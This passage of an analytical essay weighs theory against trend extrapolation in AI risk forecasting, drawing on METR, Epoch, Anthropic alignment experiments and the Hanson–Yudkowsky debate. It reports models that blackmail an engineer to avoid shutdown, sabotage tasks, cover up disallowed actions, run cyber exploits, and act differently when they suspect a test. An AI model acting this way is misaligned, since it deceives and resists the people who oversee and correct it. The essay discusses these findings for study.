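The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) estimated faster recent growth after it replaced part of its task set in January. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the relation between human time and difficulty for AI is close to the one METR assumes, so this problem affects the older part of the trend more than the recent part.

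The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, since weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical model, which estimates a capability for each AI and a difficulty for each benchmark, and predicts scores from the gap between the two. The model can compare two AIs that never took the same test, as long as other AIs' scores connect the tests they did take.

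The scale's units are a convention, so a given rise in the score doesn't correspond to any fixed increase in useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The six included the two that top the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable and Astra roughly tie on the index, but Fable scored 17 points higher when people graded the work.

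Much of the recent speed-up may be specific to work that computers can check. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can automatically reward a model for correct answers. METR's update included tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at such tasks too. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar".

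Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizon on these tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, though these ratios are rough because the estimates were reconstructed from Epoch's index. A constant gap would matter less than the ratios suggest, because a factor of 40 is between five and six doublings, or about a year and a half at the current rate. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that ability at real work is improving more slowly than the chart shows.

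### Whether good behaviour will last

People who work on alignment disagree about how reassuring well-behaved models are. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

Some of the best evidence on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations comes from experiments at Anthropic. In 2025 the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training out this behaviour and checked whether each improvement extended beyond the tests.

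Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declines a temptation much like those in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these transcripts brought it to about 1 per cent. However, training on imitations of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, which cover other situations. The researchers therefore consider it risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

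Training data that looked less like the tests worked better. In one dataset, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so Claude never has to resist a temptation itself. Training on this dataset matched the best earlier result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not written to be about blackmail. The benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

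This is evidence that alignment can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but the experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about the effect of scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide a little evidence on this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise remedies for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and the best remedies also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The difference in capability between present systems and superhuman ones would be much bigger, and researchers already knew how to measure these failures.

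*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up disallowed actions. The two Anthropic documents are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over and some didn't. Together they suggest that a low rate of misbehaviour in a test is a poor basis for a forecast without knowing what kind of training produced it.

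### The usual pace of change

The computer scientist Boaz Barak clearly states the empirical side's outlook in his 2025 essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He assumes that even superhuman AI will be, to a significant extent, a scaled-up version of current models. If so, lessons from current models will remain relevant, and researchers can develop and test safety methods now. He also concludes that a method showing no signs of working on current models probably won't work on future ones. He expects AI to improve continuously and unevenly, with no single moment at which it reaches human level.

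Barak thought that AI would reach human-level technical ability within two to four years but that its effects on the economy and society would take significantly longer. Narayanan and Kapoor find a similar delay reassuring, but Barak doesn't, because precautions also spread slowly. Airlines and passengers have strong reasons to want safe flights, yet it took 50 years to reduce deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about 100. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a formula that programs use to check whether anyone has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks emerged in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

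The slowness of institutions supports optimism if people expect it to delay dangerous uses of AI, but pessimism if they expect it to delay safeguards. Forecasters who rely on reference classes also have to choose which of the two to apply them to. The outcome depends on which spreads more slowly, and an average over past technologies won't show that. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that organizations are most cautious about the uses that could do the most harm. That seems right for hospitals and power stations, but it is less clear for a company that uses AI to develop its next AI.

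### Which regularity to extend

Even a perfect record of the past can be extrapolated in more than one way. For example, one quantity might start at 1 and double every period, while another starts at 1 and grows at nearly the same rate at first but has a ceiling of 1,000. After n periods, the first is 2^n, and the second, which follows a logistic curve, is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 2^−n).

| Periods | Exponential | Logistic |
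|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

The two curves differ by less than 1 per cent after three periods and by a factor of two only after about ten. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, so a forecaster with measurements of that quality could hardly tell the curves apart even then. Better measurements would show the bend once it was under way. To choose between the curves before that, a forecaster needs a view of what drives the growth and what could limit it.

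People have proposed several such views of AI. One is that companies have recently been devoting a rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. That share can't exceed 100 per cent, so the extra growth from this source should end. Another is that AI is now speeding up AI research, which could make growth faster than exponential. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress, but that METR had no decisive evidence.

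Both of these are modest theories that researchers can check against data within a year or two. Extrapolation always requires some theory, though this doesn't vindicate arguments from idealized agents. People who think they have extrapolated without a theory are probably using one they haven't stated.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the difficulty is not limited to fitting curves. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green",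 so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Goodman's answer was that we project "green" because people have long projected it successfully.

The AI debate contains less contrived pairs of generalizations that fit the same evidence. "This model behaves well" and "this model behaves well in situations like its tests" fit the same test scores. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on imitations of the tests, and for those models the second statement was much closer to the truth. METR's trend could likewise hold for tasks in general or only for tasks with checkable answers. In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, Scott Alexander suggests that an AI might end up aligned on short tasks but not on long ones, because nobody has time to train it on examples that last for years.

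Researchers can produce the ambiguity deliberately. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents researchers trained them on beforehand. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with both sets of values. Goodman's answer doesn't help much here, because nobody has a long history of successful predictions about systems like these.

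### Emergent behaviour and anchors

Steinhardt's case for taking thought experiments seriously starts from the empirical record. Large systems often do things that small ones don't, which the physicist Philip Anderson summarized as "more is different". Uranium produces a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed densely together, and a few more cars cause a jam only on a road that is already busy. Machine learning has similar cases, such as large language models' ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which developers had not directly trained for. Steinhardt argues that someone who extrapolates consistently should therefore expect more such surprises, and should give some weight to methods that consider systems unlike the present ones.

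Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. If an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right 80 per cent of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 11 per cent of the time. This rises to 35 per cent if its accuracy on each part is 90 per cent, and to 90 per cent if its accuracy is 99 per cent. Steady improvement on the parts therefore looks like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored. This weakens the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle. It is less reassuring in practice, because a user or an attacker often needs the whole answer, and forecasters have to know in advance which underlying quantity to track.

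Steinhardt advises using several anchors, familiar things from which to start a prediction. Current systems show how machine learning works but provide no information about abilities that have yet to emerge. Humans have many of those abilities, though they acquired them very differently. Thought experiments about ideal optimizers draw attention to failures that the other two anchors would not suggest, such as scheming, but they leave out nearly all the detail.

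The blackmail results show why a single basis for predicting AI behaviour is rarely enough. Thought experiments about agents that resist shutdown had given researchers a reason to look for this behaviour, but Kutasov and colleagues think it had a cause that those thought experiments hadn't suggested. In their view, the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned about AI characters, many of which come from science fiction. Consistent with this, the models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A defender of instrumental convergence could still point out that one model justified blackmail by writing that being switched off would end its ability to serve its goal.

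### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares gave the most direct argument against extrapolating from good behaviour. He predicted that AI abilities would at some point begin to carry over to many new domains, and that alignment would not carry over with them. He called this the sharp left turn.

He expects the two to diverge because experience corrects mistakes about facts and methods but doesn't correct goals. A system with false beliefs about engineering will build bridges that fall down, whereas a system with the wrong goal can pursue it very successfully. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, and for a long time human behaviour served that end reasonably well. Then human abilities extended to agriculture, science and space travel, and people used some of those abilities to invent contraception,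 which lets them have fewer children.

Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that human evolution is a poor guide to AI. He argues that human abilities rose suddenly because culture let people pass on what they learned, most of which had previously died with them. AI training already preserves what a network learns, so he expects no similar jump. Developers can also inspect a model's behaviour and deliberately retrain it, which natural selection couldn't do. These points weaken the analogy considerably, but they don't address Soares's claim that nothing outside the developers' own efforts pushes an AI's goals in the right direction.

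Good behaviour today can't refute a prediction about what happens after the sharp left turn. But Soares's reasoning also implies that abilities should spread to new settings more easily than good behaviour does, and researchers can look for that now. Something like this happened with Claude 4. Almost all of its alignment training consisted of ordinary conversations, which had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. Once the models could also use software tools and act on their own, that training no longer covered everything they could do, and Kutasov and colleagues think this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail. A pessimist can call this a small left turn, while an optimist can answer that Anthropic found the gap in testing and reduced the measured misbehaviour to near zero in later models. They would still disagree about whether developers will find the next such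 gap while the AI is weak enough to correct.

### Models that suspect a test

Forecasts based on safety tests assume that a model acts the same way outside them. But recent models sometimes remark that a scenario looks artificial, and this suspicion may change what they do. A model could behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it treats the scenario as fiction with nothing at stake. Because the error could go in either direction, testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the measured rate.

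Reading a model's written reasoning helps only when the suspicion appears there, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Researchers are trying to work directly on models' internal activity. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on this kind of suspicion in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple adjustments to internal activity worked better than complicated methods. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, took this as a reason to judge such research by whether it succeeds at concrete tasks on today's models.

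## What trust in theory is, and what it is confused with

Nearly everyone in the debate uses both theory and extrapolation. Yudkowsky cites the Apollo programme, and the researchers who looked for blackmail in language models had a theoretical reason to look. We can therefore learn little about which method someone trusts from the arguments they use. We can see which one they trust only when the methods lead to different answers and they have to settle on one credence.

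### A weight that shows in conflicts

Suppose a researcher thinks that the theoretical arguments alone would justify a credence of 80 per cent that an advanced AI will resist shutdown, and that the behaviour of present models alone would justify 10 per cent. If she settles on 45 per cent, she has moved half of the way from 10 to 80, so her trust in theory on this question is 0.5. If she settles on 17 per cent, it is 0.1. In general:

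trust in theory = (final credence − extrapolated credence) / (theoretical credence − extrapolated credence)

A plain average is a crude way to combine evidence, but it shows what the term means. It also shows why trust in theory is a disposition, which a person can have even when her estimates don't reveal it. If both methods gave 40 per cent and she settled on 40, the formula would give 0/0 and we couldn't tell how much she trusts theory.

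Someone has more trust in theory if they move further towards the theoretical answer in such conflicts, and do so on many different questions. A high credence in catastrophe doesn't show trust in theory, because a theory can also imply that the risk is low. Someone shows low trust if they can find no mistake in an argument and still hardly change their view, but not if they reject it because they found a mistake.

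In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes that he sometimes tells people "I see no problem with your reasoning" and adds that he isn't giving it much weight. To change his mind, they would have to make the argument less uncertain.

Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite position in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He said he was liable to trust a causal argument over an extrapolated trend if the argument reached deeper causes and the support for it was lopsided enough. He wondered which method had usually won such conflicts in the past, but had trouble thinking of a case.

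Both positions concern theories that nobody has tested on the kind of case in question. People who distrust arguments about idealized agents don't object to engineers using well-tested physics to calculate the path of the first moon rocket before its launch.

### Inside and outside views

Many people would describe the disagreement as one between the inside view and the outside view, a distinction Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew in 1993. *Inside vs. outside view* explains that taking the inside view means predicting from the details of the case, while taking the outside view means predicting from how similar cases turned out. A family planning a new kitchen takes the inside view when they add up the time for each job, and the outside view when they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took.

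An inside view need not contain much theory, however. In its recent investigation of Anthropic, for example, METR took an inside view by studying one company in great detail, but it relied on measurements and interviews and needed no premise about idealized agents. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the company's combined benchmark score had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

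The terms "inside view" and "outside view" are also now used too loosely to be very useful. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, noted that people used "outside view" for reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, and suspicion of anything that sounds weird. One well-known forecasting model appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses involved reference classes, and he worried that the good reputation of reference classes led people to trust the other methods too.

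Kokotajlo also objected to the argument that, because nobody has ever seen an AI takeoff (a rapid rise in what AI can do), people must take the outside view of it. He thought this was backwards, since reference classes work best when there are plenty of past cases. He advised people to name the method they are actually using.

### Sequences and clusters

Karnofsky drew a different distinction, between sequence thinking and cluster thinking. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts the conclusion that follows. In cluster thinking, a person considers the decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions, limiting how much an uncertain perspective can count.

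His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people colonize space. The sequence thinker cuts the estimated value of the space charity by 95 per cent because the estimate is speculative, then by 75 per cent for doubts about the organization, 80 per cent because experts prefer vaccination, and 95 per cent because such charities have a worse record. These cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original estimate. The sequence thinker cuts the vaccination estimate by only 75 per cent, so the space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the original vaccination estimate. That is easy to imagine when the estimate includes everyone who might live on other planets. The cluster thinker chooses vaccination however high the space charity's estimate is, because it comes from a single shaky calculation.

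The argument for AI catastrophe is often a long chain that ends in an enormous loss, so sequence thinkers may well be more receptive to it. But the vaccination estimate is also a sequence. It divides a measured fall in the death rate by a measured cost, and someone who trusted only measurement could accept every step. Cluster thinking is also a way of making decisions, and Karnofsky notes that it can leave beliefs unsettled. Someone might give catastrophe a 30 per cent probability on theoretical grounds and still refuse to let that determine where their money goes.

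### Foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock borrowed another pair of labels, hedgehogs and foxes, from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), hedgehogs are forecasters who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes are those who combine many smaller ones. Tetlock found that the foxes were more accurate. Karnofsky considers this distinction close to his own, and quotes Tetlock's remark that foxes do inside their heads "what you'd do with a whole group of hedgehogs".

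A hedgehog's big idea can be either a theory or a trend. Yudkowsky may look like a hedgehog with a theory, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil built most of his forecasts on a trend, the exponential growth of computing power. Yudkowsky complained in 2008 that Kurzweil drew his graphs well past the point at which $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Steinhardt combines half a dozen anchors like a fox, but he still gives thought experiments half as much weight as current systems.

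### Familiarity with the arguments

Trust in theory could also just be knowledge of it. People who know little about AI safety tend to be less worried, and one might expect anyone who studied the arguments properly to be persuaded.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* shows that someone can understand the theory and still doubt the premise that connects it to AI risk. Grace, who wrote it, had earlier defended the view that incoherent agents are under pressure to become coherent, so she knew that material very well. In *Counterarguments* she points out that "goal-directedness" is vague. Economic pressure, training and coherence arguments may each favour some kind of goal-directed behaviour, but not necessarily the kind that makes a system want to control the universe.

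The effect of familiarity may still depend on trust. Karnofsky observes that sequence thinkers often ask naive questions about a new subject but eventually understand it deeply, whereas cluster thinkers start with reasonable beliefs and "don't improve nearly as much with more study". If he is right, the same reading list would change sequence thinkers' views much more than cluster thinkers', so researchers measuring trust in theory would have to compare people who have read about the same amount.

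Yudkowsky thinks of this trust as something like a skill. In his 2021 conversations with Ngo, he complained that the people he argues with have usually never worked with a deep generalization and seen it hold in cases where nobody expected it to apply. On his account, people who have had that experience trust theory because they have learned when it works. This may explain why some people trust theory more than others, but he offers no evidence that people with this experience also judge theories about AI better.

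### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would suddenly overpower everyone else. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would do this without warning at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent. But Hanson listed among their points of agreement that mathematics and deep insights can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies. We would not expect him to agree with this if trust in theory explained the gap between their estimates.

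Hanson drew on the economics of growth. By his count, growth had jumped to a faster rate four times, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The pattern suggested that another jump was likely within a century or so, after which the economy would take between a week and a month to double. The gains from farming and industry had spread quite widely, and he expected the same of the next jump. He put the chance that the pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half.

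Yudkowsky regarded this as extrapolation from the surface of events. Past progress came from human brains that always ran at the same speed, so he saw no reason for the pattern to continue once minds a million times faster did the research. He wouldn't say how much progress would speed up, but he called the argument that it would "so strong that even Reality ought to be persuaded". He compared the change to the appearance of the first self-copying molecule. An observer of the universe before then could not have extrapolated from stars and rocks to squirrels.

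Hanson replied that every prediction ignores most of the details, and that it should be judged by whether its way of simplifying has been useful before, not by whether it deals with surface or depth. We look at a hammer's handle to find out whether it is comfortable to hold, and at its colour and texture to find out whether it would look good on a wall. Thousands of researchers had spent decades trying out the concepts of growth economics on other cases, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out most of his concepts himself. Since new theories are easy to invent, Hanson wanted people to test them on familiar things before applying them to the distant future.

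Yudkowsky asked how anyone who followed this rule could have predicted human intelligence before it existed, and Hanson conceded that some observers wouldn't have had enough evidence. Yudkowsky also argued that a long record of use can verify less than it seems to. His example was a theory of growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones three at a time. A hundred ideas can form 161,700 such combinations, far more than anyone could explore, so the historical data support only the claim that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any other theory with that consequence fits the data equally well. Hanson asked whether this was supposed to show that the whole field was useless, or that Yudkowsky's own abstractions were just as good.

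Hanson and Yudkowsky both relied heavily on theory, but they differed about what justifies relying on a particular theory. Hanson wanted it to have succeeded in other cases, while Yudkowsky would accept a strong causal argument when no similar cases existed. In 2021, Yudkowsky said that he had concentrated too much on answering Hanson in front of an audience that kept agreeing with Hanson's arguments, and had therefore missed the possibility that AI would advance quickly through computing power alone, without improving itself. He didn't conclude that he should have relied less on theory.

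### LeCun and Turner

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is one of the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe. Some of his main reasons are theoretical, although his career building neural networks could make him look like an empiricist.

In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun argued that systems which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time cannot be reliable. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1 per cent, that probability is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. He concluded that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, however impressive their recent progress looks.

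The mathematics is correct. The difficulty is in the bridging premise, as it was with the arguments about idealized agents. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Current models often notice and correct their mistakes, and they can complete tasks that take a person a week, which would be almost impossible if e were anywhere near 1 per cent. LeCun could answer that the formula was never meant to cover the searching and checking that these systems add to the language model. Either way, he was willing to set a theoretical argument against a strong upward trend.

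LeCun also has a theory of motives. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, and that machines can be intelligent without it. This argument directly opposes instrumental convergence, which does not require an inherited urge, and is no more empirical than it. On safety engineering, LeCun relies instead on the history of a past technology. In 2024 he compared people who want to control superhuman AI now to someone in 1925 who urgently wanted to make jet airliners safe.

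Alex Turner seems to have moved in the other direction, from proving theorems about power-seeking to attacking arguments of that kind. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he contends that the counting argument provides essentially no evidence that current training methods will eventually produce dangerous systems. He also thinks that Bostrom misunderstood reinforcement learning in *Superintelligence* and sent researchers in the wrong direction.

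The formula above doesn't apply here, although this looks like a loss of trust in theory. Turner believes he has found specific mistakes in the arguments, so his refusal to follow them is little evidence of how he treats arguments he can't fault. His central objection, that reward is a tool for adjusting a network and need not become its goal, is itself a general claim about training. He may have replaced a theory of ideal agents with a theory of learning and still trust theory about as much as before.

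### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, is among the most alarmed groups in the field, and it draws its forecasts largely from measured trends. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that METR's time horizons were a poor basis for this forecast, because nobody knows what horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5, and successive doublings take the speed-up to 2, 3 and 5.

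METR's investigation of Anthropic then surprised them. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (80 per cent of the extra 0.9). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of this below 4 per cent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) ran several new extrapolations in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Most put the arrival of AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, and one put it in mid-2028. All the authors now consider 2027 likely unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

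People who change their forecasts this much because of one set of measurements trust trends. But trends alone don't account for their alarm. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research. The group's model assumes that AI able to do this research will soon surpass experts in other fields. People with longer timelines dispute that assumption, because progress in other fields may depend on data that takes time to collect.

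Lifland and colleagues also write that companies are not on track to align such systems, and no trend in their forecast shows this. The issue came up when Kokotajlo met Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, on a podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the two agreed on much more than he had expected and disagreed mainly about timing. Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50. Patel says another crux was how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo extends the trend in ability but expects misaligned AIs to take control within a few years unless companies slow down, so he can't be extending the good behaviour in the same way. He may have theoretical reasons, or he may give more weight to the cases in which models have behaved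 badly.

### Three weights

These people don't fit on a single scale from theory to data. The table gives a rough reading of their arguments, with Narayanan and Kapoor added for comparison.

| | Untested theory | Trends in AI | Historical base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | High | Low | Low |
| Hanson in 2008 | Low, but high for tested economic theory | Fairly high; progress then looked slow | High |
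| LeCun | High on the limits of language models | Low | Fairly high on safety |
| AI Futures Project | Unclear; perhaps high on alignment | High on ability | Low |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Low | Low as a guide to social effects | High |

The last two rows show the problem most clearly. Both groups base their forecasts on data, but one extrapolates from the recent progress of AI and the other from the slow spread of earlier technologies. Suppose AI trends alone would justify a 70 per cent credence that AI will surpass experts within five years, while historical base rates alone would justify 5 per cent and theory alone 50 per cent. Two people trust theory equally, each giving it a weight of 0.2. The first gives trends a weight of 0.7 and base rates 0.1, and arrives at about 60 per cent. The second swaps those two weights and arrives at about 20 per cent.

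It is better to describe trust in theory, in AI trends and in historical base rates separately, at least for questions about how soon AI will surpass people, how abruptly, and how well society will cope. A single scale may be adequate for the question of whether AI's goals will be dangerous by default, because there are hardly any comparable historical cases and the main conflict is between theory and the behaviour of present models. Even there, giving more weight to theory makes a person more worried only if the theory they find convincing is a worrying one. LeCun and Yudkowsky both argue from general principles about where motives come from, but they disagree about the danger.

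## How one difference in trust could shift many answers at once

Trust in theory could explain why people's answers to separate cruxes tend to correlate. To do so, it has to be a common cause, a single factor that affects several answers and so makes them correlate even though none affects another. We can't infer what someone believes about AI from their trust in theory, though, since LeCun and Yudkowsky accept opposing theories.

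### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the common cause principle in *The Direction of Time* (1956). It says that if two events, A and B, occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so that p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B), then either one causes the other or some earlier factor C causes both. If C is responsible, the correlation disappears once we hold C fixed, and Reichenbach said that C screens A off from B.

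Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre company, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to it. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants, and one time in ten the food is tainted. Each then has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill, compared with 10 per cent otherwise, so each is ill 17 per cent of the time overall. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9 per cent of nights, but in fact both are ill on 7.3 per cent. When the food is tainted, the chance that both fall ill is 64 per cent, the product of their separate chances (0.8 × 0.8). Someone who knows whether the food was tainted therefore learns nothing more about one actor's health from the other's.

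In the hypothesis about AI, trust in theory corresponds to the food, and alarming answers to two cruxes correspond to the illnesses. Among people who trust theory equally, an alarming answer to one crux should therefore not help predict the answer to another. This claim is about groups, and individuals may be exceptions. When both actors are ill, there is still a 12 per cent chance that the food was fine. Similarly, a person who gives the alarming answer to every crux may not have unusually high trust in theory.

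A correlation that vanished in this way would support the hypothesis without proving it, because other causal structures would produce the same result. Someone might first become convinced that AI will have dangerous goals, then come to trust theory because it predicted this, and then accept what theory implies about how abruptly AI will improve. Trust would then be an intermediate step between the two beliefs, not their common cause, but holding it fixed would still remove the correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that a factor can satisfy all of Reichenbach's conditions and not be a common cause.

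A common cause is also too easy to find if nobody has to observe it. Mathematicians have proved that, in ordinary probability theory, any correlation can be made to disappear by adding a hidden factor and holding it fixed. To test the hypothesis, researchers therefore need to measure trust in theory separately from the opinions it is supposed to explain. They also need to compare people at one time, because average opinions on two cruxes could drift together over the years without a common cause. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, for example, are correlated because both have risen for centuries, but nobody thinks they share a cause.

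### A model with one varying weight

The earlier formula for trust in theory averaged credences. The algebra is simpler with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial. With natural logarithms, a credence of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 73 per cent is 1 and 92 per cent is 2.5, while 27 and 8 per cent are −1 and −2.5. For a given person and crux i, let

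L_i = a_i + t·T_i + (1 − t)·E_i + noise_i

Here L_i is the person's log-odds for the alarming answer, t is their trust in theory, and T_i and E_i are the log-odds that theory and extrapolation would each support alone. The constant a_i covers any other consideration that affects everyone equally, and the noise covers whatever is peculiar to this person's view of this crux. Rearranging gives

L_i = a_i + E_i + t·(T_i − E_i) + noise_i

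Only t and the noise differ from person to person. If the noise on each crux is independent of t and of the noise on every other crux, the constants drop out of the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together:

Cov(L_i, L_j) = Var(t)·(T_i − E_i)·(T_j − E_j)

Suppose that on each of two cruxes, theory alone would justify a credence of 92 per cent and extrapolation alone 8 per cent, a gap of about 5 in log-odds. Let trust, t, have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise a standard deviation of 1. The covariance between the two answers is then 0.04 × 5 × 5 = 1. Each answer has a variance of 2, half from trust and half from noise, so the correlation is 1/2.

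The effect of trust accumulates across cruxes. If we ignore a_i and the noise, a person with trust of 0.3 has a credence of 27 per cent in the alarming answer on every crux of this kind, and a person with trust of 0.7 has a credence of 73 per cent. Neither is close to certain on any of them. If catastrophe required the alarming answer on six such cruxes, and each person multiplied their credences as Carlsmith did, their estimates of the risk would be 0.04 per cent and 15 per cent, which differ by a factor of about 400.

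If extrapolation is instead the more alarming method on one of the two cruxes, so that the gap there is −5, the covariance becomes −1 and the correlation −0.5. People who trust theory would then be less worried than others about that crux and more worried about the other. If the two methods agreed on a crux, trust would not affect people's answers to it. High trust in theory therefore leads to more alarming answers on every crux only if theory is the more alarming method on each one.

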